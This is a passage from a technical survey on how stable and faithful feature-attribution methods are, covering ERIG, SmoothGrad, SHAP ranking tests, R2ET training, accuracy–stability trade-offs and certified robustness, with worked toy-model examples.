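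$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}, \qquad I_i(x) = \sum_{\text{steps}} w_i\,\delta f .$$

The weights at each step sum to 1, so the scores still add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. The formula gives the most even weights (maximum entropy) that keep the weighted average of the squared slopes above a chosen threshold. In practice, Myana and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ instead of the threshold. A low temperature gives nearly all of $\delta f$ to the steepest feature, and a high one divides it almost evenly among the features.

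The ripple model illustrates the effect of the temperature at a single step. The model's gradient changes from $(2, 1)$ at $x_1 = 0$ to $(0, 1)$ at $x_1 = \pi/100$.

| Weighting | Weights at $x_1 = 0$ | Weights at $x_1 = \pi/100$ | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared slopes (IDGI) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0, 1) | 1.13 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 0.3$ | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.03, 0.97) | 1.37 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.44 |
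| ERIG, $\tau = 300$ | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.499, 0.501) | 0.005 |

Raising the temperature $\tau$ from 3 to 300 makes the weights almost a hundred times more stable when measured by distance, but the top feature still changes in every row. At any single step, a larger squared slope gets a larger weight whatever the temperature, so changing $\tau$ cannot change the order. It can change the order over a whole path, because steps with different $\delta f$ add up differently. But once $\tau$ is much larger than the squared slopes, the gaps between the scores all shrink in proportion to $1/\tau$, so raising $\tau$ further leaves the ranking essentially fixed.

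Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small perturbation on the attribution into two parts. The **model response** is the part that arises because the output now changes by different amounts along the path, with the weights held fixed. The **weight variation** is the part that arises because the method divides the original output changes differently. For a perturbation $\eta$, they prove that, up to terms of order $\|\eta\|^2$,

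$$\|\Delta I\| \le \Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g |\Gamma|\Big)\|\eta\| \;+\; \frac{L_f^2 L_g |\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\| ,$$

where $L_f$ is the steepest slope of the model, $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which its gradient changes, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. The first term limits the model response and doesn't depend on the temperature. The second limits the weight variation, and doubling $\tau$ halves it.

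This division is sensible because an attribution should change when the model's output does. But the variation in weights also distinguishes one feature from another, so removing it entirely would give every feature the same score. The theorem can't be used to choose how much variation to remove, because nobody can compute $L_f$ and $L_g$ exactly for a deep network. Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3, which worked well for several image models.

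### The 90-fold improvement

They then attacked ERIG, IDGI and integrated gradients on ImageNet images, using six networks. In each attack, they searched for a perturbation that would change the attribution's direction as much as possible without changing the predicted class or changing any input value by more than 0.1. Each search took 100 steps from each of three starting points. For ReLU networks, they ran the search on the usual copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU.

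Myana and colleagues report that ERIG was about 90 times more stable than the next-best method on average. The figure is their own and comes from a preprint. It averages the ratios for three measures, and they tell rather different stories:

| Measure | Average improvement over the next-best method | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between attributions | 129-fold | 10 to 257 |
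| That distance divided by the size of the perturbation | 127-fold | 13 to 246 |
| Relative change in attribution divided by relative change in input | 22-fold | 4 to 63 |

Only the last measure accounts for the size of the scores. Dividing one unit of output evenly among 150,528 features gives an attribution of length 0.0026, while giving it all to one feature gives a length of 1. A method that spreads its scores thinly will therefore look stable when measured by distance, simply because its attributions are short. The 22-fold figure is fairer, and still large.

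The attack may have been less effective against ERIG than against the other methods. On the transformer ViT-Base, attacked inputs changed integrated gradients attributions nearly three times as much as random noise did (1.29 versus 0.47), but changed ERIG attributions hardly more than random noise did (0.00032 versus 0.00030). Either no small perturbation changes ERIG much more than random noise does, or the attack failed to find one. The attack was not tested on SmoothGrad, although its attributions are also differentiable.

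None of these tests measures top-k overlap, which is a more important gap for anyone who reads a short list of features. ERIG led the strongest competitor by an average of just 0.44 per cent on three faithfulness tests that depend only on the order of the pixels, so its advantage in distance does not seem to come with a very different ranking. Part of that advantage comes from ignoring the sign of each slope. When Myana and colleagues restored the signs, the largest change under random noise grew by a factor of 2 to about 200, depending on the network.

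### When two runs on the same input disagree

SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME also vary from run to run, because they rely on random samples. In the ripple model at $x_1 = 0$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.02$ reduces the gap between the two features' attributions from 1 to 0.135. With 50 samples, the estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 0.1, so roughly one run in twelve will rank the wrong feature first, even if the input isn't perturbed.

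*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The experiment also converted age from a number into bands and compared the feature rankings before and after, using the same random seed. LIME's rankings agreed more closely across this change than across two runs on unchanged data with different seeds. Using the same seed helps isolate the effect of a change, but it hides how much each ranking varies with the seed.

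Sampling noise falls as the number of samples rises, so the practical question is when to stop. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, answer it with hypothesis tests. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have estimated scores $\hat\phi_i > \hat\phi_j$, and single samples of those scores have variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. When the closest rival is the feature just below, their test accepts the order if

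$$\frac{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)/n}} > z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per feature, $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. The use of $\alpha/2$ allows for the fact that the leading feature may be leading by luck. To verify a ranking, the procedure tests the top feature against all those below it, then the next feature, and stops at the first failure. A variant checks only which features belong in the top $k$, ignoring their order.

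Solving for $n$ gives the number of samples that a pair is likely to need:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2).$$

For the loan applicant, the exact SHAP scores are 0.24 for age, 0.175 for savings and 0.10 for income. A single sample for savings is either 0.075 or 0.275, and one for income is either 0 or 0.2, so both have a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, separating savings from income takes about 10 samples per feature. If the gap between their scores were a tenth as wide, it would take about 960.

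Testing after every batch and stopping at the first success would produce too many false verifications, because each test is another chance for a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated. StableSHAP discards the samples for an unresolved pair and draws a fresh set of the estimated size. Fresh samples make the tests independent, but each test can still give a false positive, so a near-tie that takes many rounds could in principle push the error rate above $\alpha$.

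That didn't happen in the experiments, which covered 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets, with 50 runs per input. StableSHAP's worst error rate was 10 per cent at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 per cent at $\alpha = 0.2$. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but couldn't verify the order of the top five features in nine out of ten settings. On a German credit dataset with $\alpha = 0.05$, the tests could not confirm even the top feature in ordinary SHAP rankings for more than a quarter of the inputs.

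A verified ranking can still change when the input changes. With enough samples, StableSHAP would confirm age as the loan applicant's top feature. But for a similar applicant who also gets the loan, with savings of 0.59, income of 0.46 and age of 0.73, the top feature is savings, however many samples are used.

### Paying per explanation or paying once

The plain gradient takes one backward pass per explanation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad took 50 and integrated gradients took 100. ERIG makes each step of integrated gradients take about 25 per cent longer, with 200 steps on a ResNet-101 taking roughly 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3. Averaging a 200-step path method over 50 noisy copies of the input would take 10,000 passes.

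Retraining adds computation during training but none to each explanation. R2ET needs about three backward passes per training example in each epoch, including the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues' MNIST model trained on 2,400 pairs of images for up to 100 epochs, so it needed at most 720,000 passes. Integrated gradients needs 99 more passes per explanation than the plain gradient, so retraining takes less computation in total after about 7,300 explanations. A lender that explains every decision would soon pass that number, but an auditor checking a few hundred cases would not.

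The break-even point rises with the size of the training set. Retraining also produces a new model, whose predictions someone has to check again. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model. If the auditor can't compute gradients either, they are limited to methods such as SHAP and LIME, which need only the model's outputs.

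## What does stability cost in accuracy and faithfulness?

Retraining a model for stable attributions can make its predictions less accurate, and a smoother explanation method can give an inaccurate account of the model.

### Accuracy and stability as two objectives

Let $L(\theta)$ be the classification loss and $S(\theta)$ the instability of the attributions, so lower is better for both. One model **dominates** another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The **Pareto front** is the set of models that no other model dominates. There is no reason to use a model off the front, but choosing between two models on it requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a gain in stability.

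The penalty methods described so far settle this with a **weighted sum**, $L + \lambda S$. For any positive $\lambda$, the model with the lowest weighted sum lies on the front. But some models on the front never have the lowest sum, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Suppose training could produce three models:

| Model | Loss $L$ | Instability $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.40 |
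| C | 0.20 | 0.10 |

None of them dominates another. B has a lower weighted sum than A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3, and a lower one than C only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.13, so no value of $\lambda$ makes B the best choice. As $\lambda$ rises past 0.2, the best choice switches from A to C. On a graph of the two objectives, B lies above the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the front, so minimising a weighted sum never gives B. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that real fronts can have dents and gaps. A compromise may therefore exist even if every value of $\lambda$ gives either an accurate model or a stable one.

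### Steps that improve both objectives

Other methods use the gradient of each objective separately, taken with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, not its inputs. A small step from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta d$ lowers an objective if $d$ has a positive dot product with that objective's gradient.

Take a model with two weights, where the gradient of the loss is $g_L = (3, -2)$ and the gradient of the instability is $g_S = (-1, 2)$. Their dot product is −7, so a step that follows either gradient alone makes the other objective worse. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) credits to Désidéri, takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

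$$d = w\,g_L + (1-w)\,g_S, \qquad w = \arg\min_{0 \le w \le 1} \big\| w\,g_L + (1-w)\,g_S \big\|^2 .$$

Here $w = 0.375$ and $d = (0.5, 0.5)$. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) gives another rule, which removes from each gradient its component along the other and averages what is left. The table gives the rate at which each objective falls along $d$.

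| Rule | Direction $d$ | Fall in loss | Fall in instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Projection, equal weights | (1.11, 0.86) | 1.6 | 0.62 |

Equal weighting lowers the loss quickly but raises the instability. The other two rules lower both. At this step, a weighted average with $w$ between 0.35 and about 0.42 would also lower both, but that range changes with the gradients. MGDA recomputes $w$ at every step, while a fixed $\lambda$ does not change.

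MGDA stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, a condition called Pareto stationarity. For neural networks this condition is only local, so the stopping point may not be on the Pareto front. Even when it is, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that MGDA can end anywhere on the front, with no explicit control over where.

MGDA also can't stabilise an existing model if ordinary training has fully converged. The loss gradient $g_L$ is then zero, so the model is already Pareto stationary and MGDA doesn't change it, however unstable its attributions are. MGDA can find improvements in stability that don't raise the loss, but unlike a weighted sum of the two objectives, it won't trade accuracy for stability.

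### Existing multi-objective work on explanations

R2ET trains with a weighted sum of objectives. Chen and colleagues use multi-objective theory only to analyse the attacker, who wants to close any one of many gaps. They also try using MGDA's shortest-vector problem to balance the attacker's goal against keeping predictions unchanged, but they don't train R2ET with it.

No published method appears to train attributions for stability under perturbation by combining separate gradients. The closest is Fouladi and Rahmani's method, which combines the gradient of the prediction loss with the gradient of a penalty on attributions. That penalty enforces an ordering of the features on average over the data, but it does not require the ordering to stay the same under perturbation.

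Fouladi and Rahmani's only experiment uses synthetic data and a linear model, whose input-gradient attributions can't change when the input is perturbed. The combined method had a validation error of 292, compared with 1,004 for the baseline trained only on squared error. Fouladi and Rahmani take this as evidence that the constraint improves accuracy, but the baseline had probably not finished training. Fully trained, it should have the lowest training error possible for a linear model, and it should overfit little with 1,000 training points and only 11 parameters. The baseline's attributions also satisfied the constraints slightly better than the combined method's.

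Complete trade-off fronts exist for other kinds of explanation. *MOSS* (2025) computes the whole front between accuracy and stability for small sets of if-then rules. In its example, giving up a little stability from the most stable solution reduces the loss considerably. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to produce a front of counterfactuals (changes to an input that would alter its outcome), from which the user picks one.

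Gradient combination methods such as MGDA could be worth trying when training on attributions. Chen, Wu and colleagues concluded that their results hint at a need for better optimisation techniques or architectures. With IG-NORM, MGDA would at least prevent the much larger attribution term from dominating each step, though it wouldn't fix numerically unreliable second derivatives.

### What R2ET costs in accuracy

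Chen and colleagues measure predictive performance with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On MNIST, they report that the versions of R2ET on the Pareto front gain 20 to 40 per cent in top-k overlap and lose less than 2 per cent in AUC. The 40 per cent must be a relative gain, because overlap rises from 59.0 per cent with ordinary training to 85.7 at best, or about 27 points. This is still a good trade, though the task is easy. The model only has to judge whether two images, each showing a 3 or an 8, show the same digit, and the ordinary model's AUC is already 0.99. A small fall from there can matter more than it seems, because going from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles how often the model ranks a negative example above a positive one.

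Chen and colleagues also point out that at least one version of R2ET is on the front for MNIST and both brain-network datasets, BP and ADHD. This is a weak test because the most stable model in any comparison is automatically on the front, however inaccurate it is, unless another model is equally stable.

The trade-off between stability and accuracy is clearer in the ADHD results. The table combines the AUC before the attack with the overlap under the ranking attack. It includes the adversarially trained model that Chen and colleagues leave out of their plots.

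| Training | AUC | Top-50 overlap (%) | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7663 | 45.5 | yes |
| Estimated Hessian norm | 0.7619 | 58.2 | yes |
| R2ET-mm | 0.7590 | 58.8 | yes |
| Weight decay | 0.7513 | 47.6 | no |
| Softplus | 0.7443 | 42.5 | no |
| Adversarial training | 0.7325 | 59.4 | yes |
| R2ET | 0.7169 | 71.6 | yes |
| R2ET-mm, gaps only | 0.7099 | 64.2 | no |
| R2ET, gaps only | 0.7090 | 60.7 | no |

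R2ET-mm, the variant that compares just the pairs of features closest to the cut-off, raises overlap by 13 points and lowers AUC by only 0.007. The full R2ET loss raises overlap by another 13 points but lowers AUC by a further 0.042.

It is hard to call the second gain free. The title *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* may refer mainly to computation, since much of the paper's case rests on avoiding a worst-case search. But Chen and colleagues also cite R2ET's result on ADHD as a sign that a model can be both accurate and stable, and R2ET-mm would have been a better example. They state that they report ADHD models only if the AUC is at least 0.74, but four of the nine models in their table miss this threshold, including three of the four versions of R2ET. They put the Hessian penalty's BP result in brackets because its AUC is 0.024 lower than the ordinary model's, but they don't bracket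 R2ET's result on ADHD, where the AUC falls by twice as much.

On BP, R2ET-mm is both more accurate and more stable than the ordinary model, with an AUC of 0.6892 against 0.6812 and an overlap of 73.8 against 69.4 per cent. No other model in the comparison beats it on either measure except the Hessian penalty, which is slightly more stable but much less accurate.

### Choosing a model by a threshold

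For each method, Chen and colleagues discard models whose AUC on validation data is below a threshold, then keep the remaining model with the highest overlap. Some models in the table may have an AUC below 0.74 because they passed the threshold on validation data but did worse on test data.

Selecting in this way gives no credit for accuracy above the threshold. A model that barely passes beats a much more accurate one if its overlap is a point higher, so the chosen models will tend to lose as much accuracy as the threshold allows. The winner can also depend on the threshold. Applied to the ADHD table, a threshold of 0.76 selects the Hessian penalty, 0.75 or 0.74 selects R2ET-mm, 0.73 selects adversarial training, and 0.71 selects R2ET.

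The selected model also seems to depend on the attack. Adversarial training on ADHD has a pre-attack AUC of 0.7325 in the results for the ranking attack and 0.7649 in those for the squared-distance attack. An attack can't change the AUC measured before it, so the two sets of results probably describe different trained models. Anyone deploying a model has to choose one to face both attacks, so the fairest comparison would trace each method's front over its range of penalty weights and test the same models against every attack.

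### Why a penalty sometimes raises accuracy

In the Imagenette comparison, penalising the input gradient raised accuracy, but on ADHD every change to ordinary training lowered the AUC. The Imagenette baseline's low learning rate accounts for some of the difference.

The penalties also differ in that a gradient penalty discourages steep slopes everywhere, as many standard regularisers do, while R2ET's gap term rewards the model for having steeper slopes for its top features than for the rest. This could make the model depend too heavily on a few features. The ADHD results fit this explanation, since the two versions that only widen gaps lose about 0.057 of AUC and the Hessian penalty alone loses 0.004. The BP results don't fit it, since the Hessian penalty loses more there than either gap-only version.

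The effect on accuracy also depends on whether the curvature is real. In the ripple model, flattening the ripple raises the mean squared error by 0.00005 if the ripple is in the data, but lowers the error on new data by the same amount if the model fitted the ripple to noise.

The loan model's curvature comes entirely from multiplying savings by income, so removing it means replacing the product with a linear formula. If savings and income are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation is $0.5s + 0.5m - 0.25$, which is typically off by about 0.08. For an applicant with savings of 0.8, income of 0.2 and age of 0.6, the original model gives 0.46, which means refusal, while the linear version gives 0.55, which means approval. The linear version has a constant gradient, but it gets this decision wrong if the original model was right.

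*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) makes the same point about deep networks, where removing all non-linearity would reduce accuracy. It therefore uses a weaker definition of stability, which allows all the scores to grow or shrink by a common factor. By this definition, a single neuron $g(w^\top x)$ is perfectly stable, however sharply $g$ bends. The loan model is still unstable because its slopes change relative to one another.

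A penalty can also improve accuracy by adding information that the training data lack. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) penalised gradients on features known to be misleading, such as the marked patch in Decoy MNIST. The resulting models still worked on test data where the patch no longer indicated the label, while any model trained only to predict correctly would fail there. This method requires someone to know which features are misleading, and a general stability penalty does not include that information.

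### Testing faithfulness by removing features

A lender that prints the same list of features on every letter has perfectly stable but useless explanations, so we also need to measure whether an explanation fits the model.

Most faithfulness tests remove features and watch the output. Let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the input without its top $k$ features, and $x_{[k]}$ the input with only those features. Chen and colleagues average over several values of $k$, forming a set $K$:

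$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})\big|, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big|f(x) - f(x_{[k]})\big| .$$

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the top-ranked features changes the output a lot, and sufficiency is low when those features alone nearly reproduce it. A third measure, for which lower is also better, is the decision-flip fraction, the smallest share of features that changes the predicted class when removed in order from the top.

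For the original loan applicant, with removed features set to zero, the gradient's order (savings, income, age) has a comprehensiveness of 0.36 and a sufficiency of 0.23. Integrated gradients, which put age first, do better on both, with 0.42 and 0.16. The gradient gives the slopes exactly, but it does worse here because the test measures the effect of deleting features, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline are designed to divide up the effect of going from zero to the actual input. The lender's constant list happens to match the gradient's order for this applicant and so gets the same scores, which is why these measures need averaging over many inputs.

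The table compares ordinary training with the full R2ET loss, giving the ordinary value first in each pair.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decision-flip fraction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| Bank | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.27 |
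| MNIST | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 0.18 |
| ADHD | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.51 → 0.48 |
| BP | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.42 |

R2ET improves comprehensiveness on all six datasets, but it worsens sufficiency on the three tabular ones and the decision-flip fraction on three of the six. The improvement on MNIST makes sense because a smoother model's slopes hold over a longer distance, so they should better predict the effect of removing a pixel. Nothing in the table suggests that R2ET made the attributions much less faithful.

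These numbers are better for comparing two explanation methods on one model than for comparing two models. Both comprehensiveness and sufficiency fall if a model's output reacts less to missing features. On Bank, the model trained with SSR, the penalty on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, has the best sufficiency in the comparison (0.01) and the worst comprehensiveness (0.04), probably because its output barely changes whichever features are removed. The increase in both measures for R2ET on Bank could just as easily come from the model reacting more to missing features. Scoring a random ordering of the features on each model would show how much of the difference comes from the attributions.

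### Tan and Tian's trade-off

When the explanation method changes and the model doesn't, there is a stronger argument that stability costs faithfulness. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue in three steps:

- They prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has stable explanations for free.
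- If the model isn't robust, combining it with a kernel, which is a rule for averaging over nearby inputs, gives strictly more stable explanations.
- The averaging can make the explanation less faithful to the original model. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and report experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures that support the theory.

The ripple model, $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$, illustrates the trade-off. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the score of $x_1$ from 2 to $1 + \rho$ at $x_1 = 0$, and from 0 to $1 - \rho$ at $x_1 = \pi/100$, where $\rho = e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$.

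| $\sigma$ | Score at 0 | Score at $\pi/100$ | Change between them | Error in each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A score's error is its distance from the model's actual slope at that point. As the two scores move closer together, the error in both grows. Perfect stability requires giving $x_1$ the same score at both points, even though the model's slope with respect to $x_1$ is 2 at one and 0 at the other.

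Tan and Tian say that their argument holds for any model, but the size of the trade-off varies. On the loan model, SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient, so smoothing makes no difference. The first step of their argument also depends on what counts as a robust model. The ripple model's output changes smoothly and slowly, yet its gradient is unstable, and the attributions of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate while their logits barely change. A model's gradient attributions are automatically stable only if its slopes are stable as well as its outputs.

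Other work reaches similar conclusions with different methods. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* approximates the model locally by a quadratic function and finds that more stable maps explain the model less accurately. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, analyse how quickly a network's response varies across the input. They argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a grainy map can be correct. Methods such as Grad-CAM make the map less grainy by explaining a smoother surrogate of the network, and the paper measures the resulting "explanation gap" between the two.

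### Faithful to changes of what size?

The slope at a single point is a strict standard for faithfulness, and often the wrong one. At $x_1 = 0$ in the ripple model, the gradient correctly predicts that raising $x_1$ by 0.001 will raise the output by 0.002, while the heavily smoothed score predicts a rise of only 0.001. But if $x_1$ rises by $\pi/100$, the smoothed score correctly predicts that the output will rise by 0.031, and the gradient predicts twice that.

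This helps explain an experiment in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an earlier version of Yeh and colleagues' paper. Its faithfulness measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the output change an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. As the smoothing radius on MNIST grew from 0.1 to 2, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then rose. A little smoothing therefore improved both stability and faithfulness, while further smoothing made the attributions more stable but less faithful.

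Too much smoothing averages over inputs where the model behaves differently. In the crease model, $2\max(0, x_1) + x_2$, the slope for $x_1$ is 2 at $x_1 = 0.5$ and stays 2 for any change smaller than 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 often makes $x_1$ negative, where the slope is 0, so SmoothGrad gives an average of about 1.2.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) writes faithfulness and stability as two losses and optimises the explanations directly, so the user can decide how to balance the two. Because the stability loss adds up differences between the explanations of different inputs, many explanations have to be optimised together.

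### Stabilising the model or hiding its sensitivity

Two systems can have equally stable attributions for different reasons. If retraining flattens a ripple in the model's output, the plain gradient is still the new model's exact slope, and that slope varies less. Smoothing the original model's attribution leaves the ripple in place, and it still affects predictions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that a faithful explanation of a sensitive model should itself be sensitive, so an auditor who finds an unstable attribution may have learned something true about the model.

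Hiding the crease can mislead someone who acts on the explanation. Just above the crease, at $x_1 = 0.001$, SmoothGrad with a spread of 0.1 gives $x_1$ a score of about 1. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, twice what that score suggests, while lowering it by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.002. The smoothed score averages the effects in the two directions, so it predicts neither well.

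*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes models deliberately designed to produce pleasing explanations that conceal how the model works. It also discusses a practical test of usefulness, in which people tried to alter the predictions of the language model BERT. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients didn't help them lower BERT's confidence, but a linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions did help them change its labels. A linear model gives each word the same weight in every text, so its explanations are about as stable as possible. They were useful because, unlike the lender's fixed list, the weights came from the behaviour of the model being explained.

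An auditor can use the same principle to tell the two cases apart without access to the training process. They can make small changes to real inputs, run the deployed model on them, and compare the changes in output with those the attribution predicts. If the attribution is stable but its predictions are repeatedly wrong, the model is more sensitive than its explanations suggest.

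## What can be guaranteed about one input?

Testing small changes to an input may reveal that an attribution is unstable but can't prove that it is stable, because an untested change might still alter it. Proving stability requires a **certificate**, an argument that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a stated property of the attribution. That property might be the whole feature ranking, the set of top features or something weaker. Weaker properties can be certified for larger budgets.

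### How far a gap can be trusted

The simplest certificate comes from the gap between two features' scores and the rate at which it can shrink. When the input moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the gap changes by the sum of many small changes along the way:

$$h(x+\delta,i,j) = h(x,i,j) + \int_0^1 \big(H_i(x+t\delta) - H_j(x+t\delta)\big)\cdot\delta\; dt ,$$

where $H_i$ is again the row of the Hessian for feature $i$. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest length of $H_i - H_j$ anywhere in the neighbourhood. The integral can then lower the gap by at most $M_{ij}\|\delta\|$, so the pair keeps its order as long as

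$$\|\delta\| < \frac{h(x,i,j)}{M_{ij}} .$$

Chen and colleagues take the smallest of these ratios over all pairs as the radius within which no pair can flip. For the ripple model, this is the safe distance of 0.01 given earlier, while the flip actually occurs at about 0.016. The certified radius is over a third shorter because it assumes the worst curvature from the start, while the actual curvature starts at zero.

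For the loan applicant, the Hessian is constant, so the ratios are exact. The smallest is the 0.035 found earlier for savings over income, and the next is 0.20 for income over age. The full ranking is therefore guaranteed only for perturbations up to 0.035, but savings and income remain the top two features up to 0.20. A lender who names both without ranking them can offer a guarantee that covers perturbations almost six times as large.

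Taking the minimum over all pairs is a strict standard for images, because near-ties between features bring the radius close to zero however smooth the model is. Counting only pairs on opposite sides of the top-$k$ cut-off helps, but the features ranked $k$ and $k+1$ may be nearly tied too.

### Why this is not yet a usable certificate

$M_{ij}$ cannot be read directly from a deep network. A search can miss the highest curvature nearby, and an underestimate of $M_{ij}$ makes the radius too large, so the guarantee may not hold. A safe value has to be an upper bound, derived from the weights or from interval arithmetic like that used in certified training. Such bounds are loose for deep networks, and a bound ten times too high cuts the ripple model's radius from 0.01 to 0.001. If the bound holds only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input, it guarantees nothing beyond $\epsilon$, even if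 the ratio is larger than $\epsilon$.

The derivation fails where the gradient jumps. In the crease model, $2\max(0,x_1)+x_2$, the gap at $x_1 = 0.001$ is 1 and the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the ratio is infinite, but the ranking flips once $x_1$ falls by slightly more than 0.001. Chen and colleagues use ReLU networks as their ordinary models, which the proposition covers only if a smooth activation replaces ReLU. They describe R2ET as carrying a certified guarantee against all attacks, but their main results are top-k overlaps under particular attacks rather than certified radii.

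ReLU networks do allow another kind of certificate. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes one by Lee and colleagues, which calculates the distance from the input to the edge of its linear piece. The gradient is constant within that distance. In the crease example the distance is 0.001, which is the right answer. But the guarantee ends at the nearest crease, and many creases change the gradient too little to affect the ranking.

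### A bound on the attacker's search

Chen and colleagues also try to show that wide gaps slow an attacker down. The attacker tries to close any one of the $k(n-k)$ gaps between a top feature and another feature while keeping the output nearly constant. Since the easiest gap isn't known in advance, the algorithm works on all of them at once. At each iteration it approximates the gaps and the output by linear functions and looks for a short step that improves every objective. If the actual improvement is much smaller than predicted, it tries a shorter step.

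Theorem 5.1 limits the number of iterations before the algorithm reaches an approximately critical point, where the linear approximation promises an improvement of less than $\epsilon$ for at least one objective:

$$\text{iterations} \le \left\lceil (h_{\text{up}} - h_{\text{low}})\,\frac{\kappa}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil .$$

Here $h_{\text{up}}$ and $h_{\text{low}}$ are the largest and smallest values that any of the gaps takes over the allowed inputs, and $\kappa$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues argue that widening the gaps tends to raise $h_{\text{up}} - h_{\text{low}}$ and so makes the ranking harder to attack.

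The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of iterations an attack needs, so a higher limit doesn't mean that the attack takes longer. In the ripple model the gap ranges from −1 to 1, so with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is 20,000 iterations. But an attacker who raises $x_1$ in steps of 0.01 flips the ranking on the second step.

The range of the gaps is also a poor proxy for their width. The linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ has a gap of 1 everywhere, so the range is zero and the limit on iterations is at its lowest, even though no attack can succeed. Adding a ripple to that model increases the range, and once the ripple is tall enough, the ranking can flip. The limit can therefore rise as the ranking becomes less stable.

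The algorithm can also reach a critical point without flipping a pair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a pair's gap may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. The algorithm then drops that pair, tries the others, and may end without flipping any. Proving that attacks are hard would require a lower bound on the number of iterations that holds for every algorithm an attacker might use.

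### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not require a bound on curvature. Researchers first used it to protect predictions, by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and taking the class the model predicts most often.

Suppose some outcome occurs for a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud of points shifted by $\delta$, and the two clouds overlap. However irregular the model is, the share for $x+\delta$ is at least

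$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $p = 0.75$, a shift of $0.67\sigma$ can lower the share to 0.5 but no further. The noise gives the averaged quantity a known maximum rate of change, which the ratio of gap to curvature lacks.

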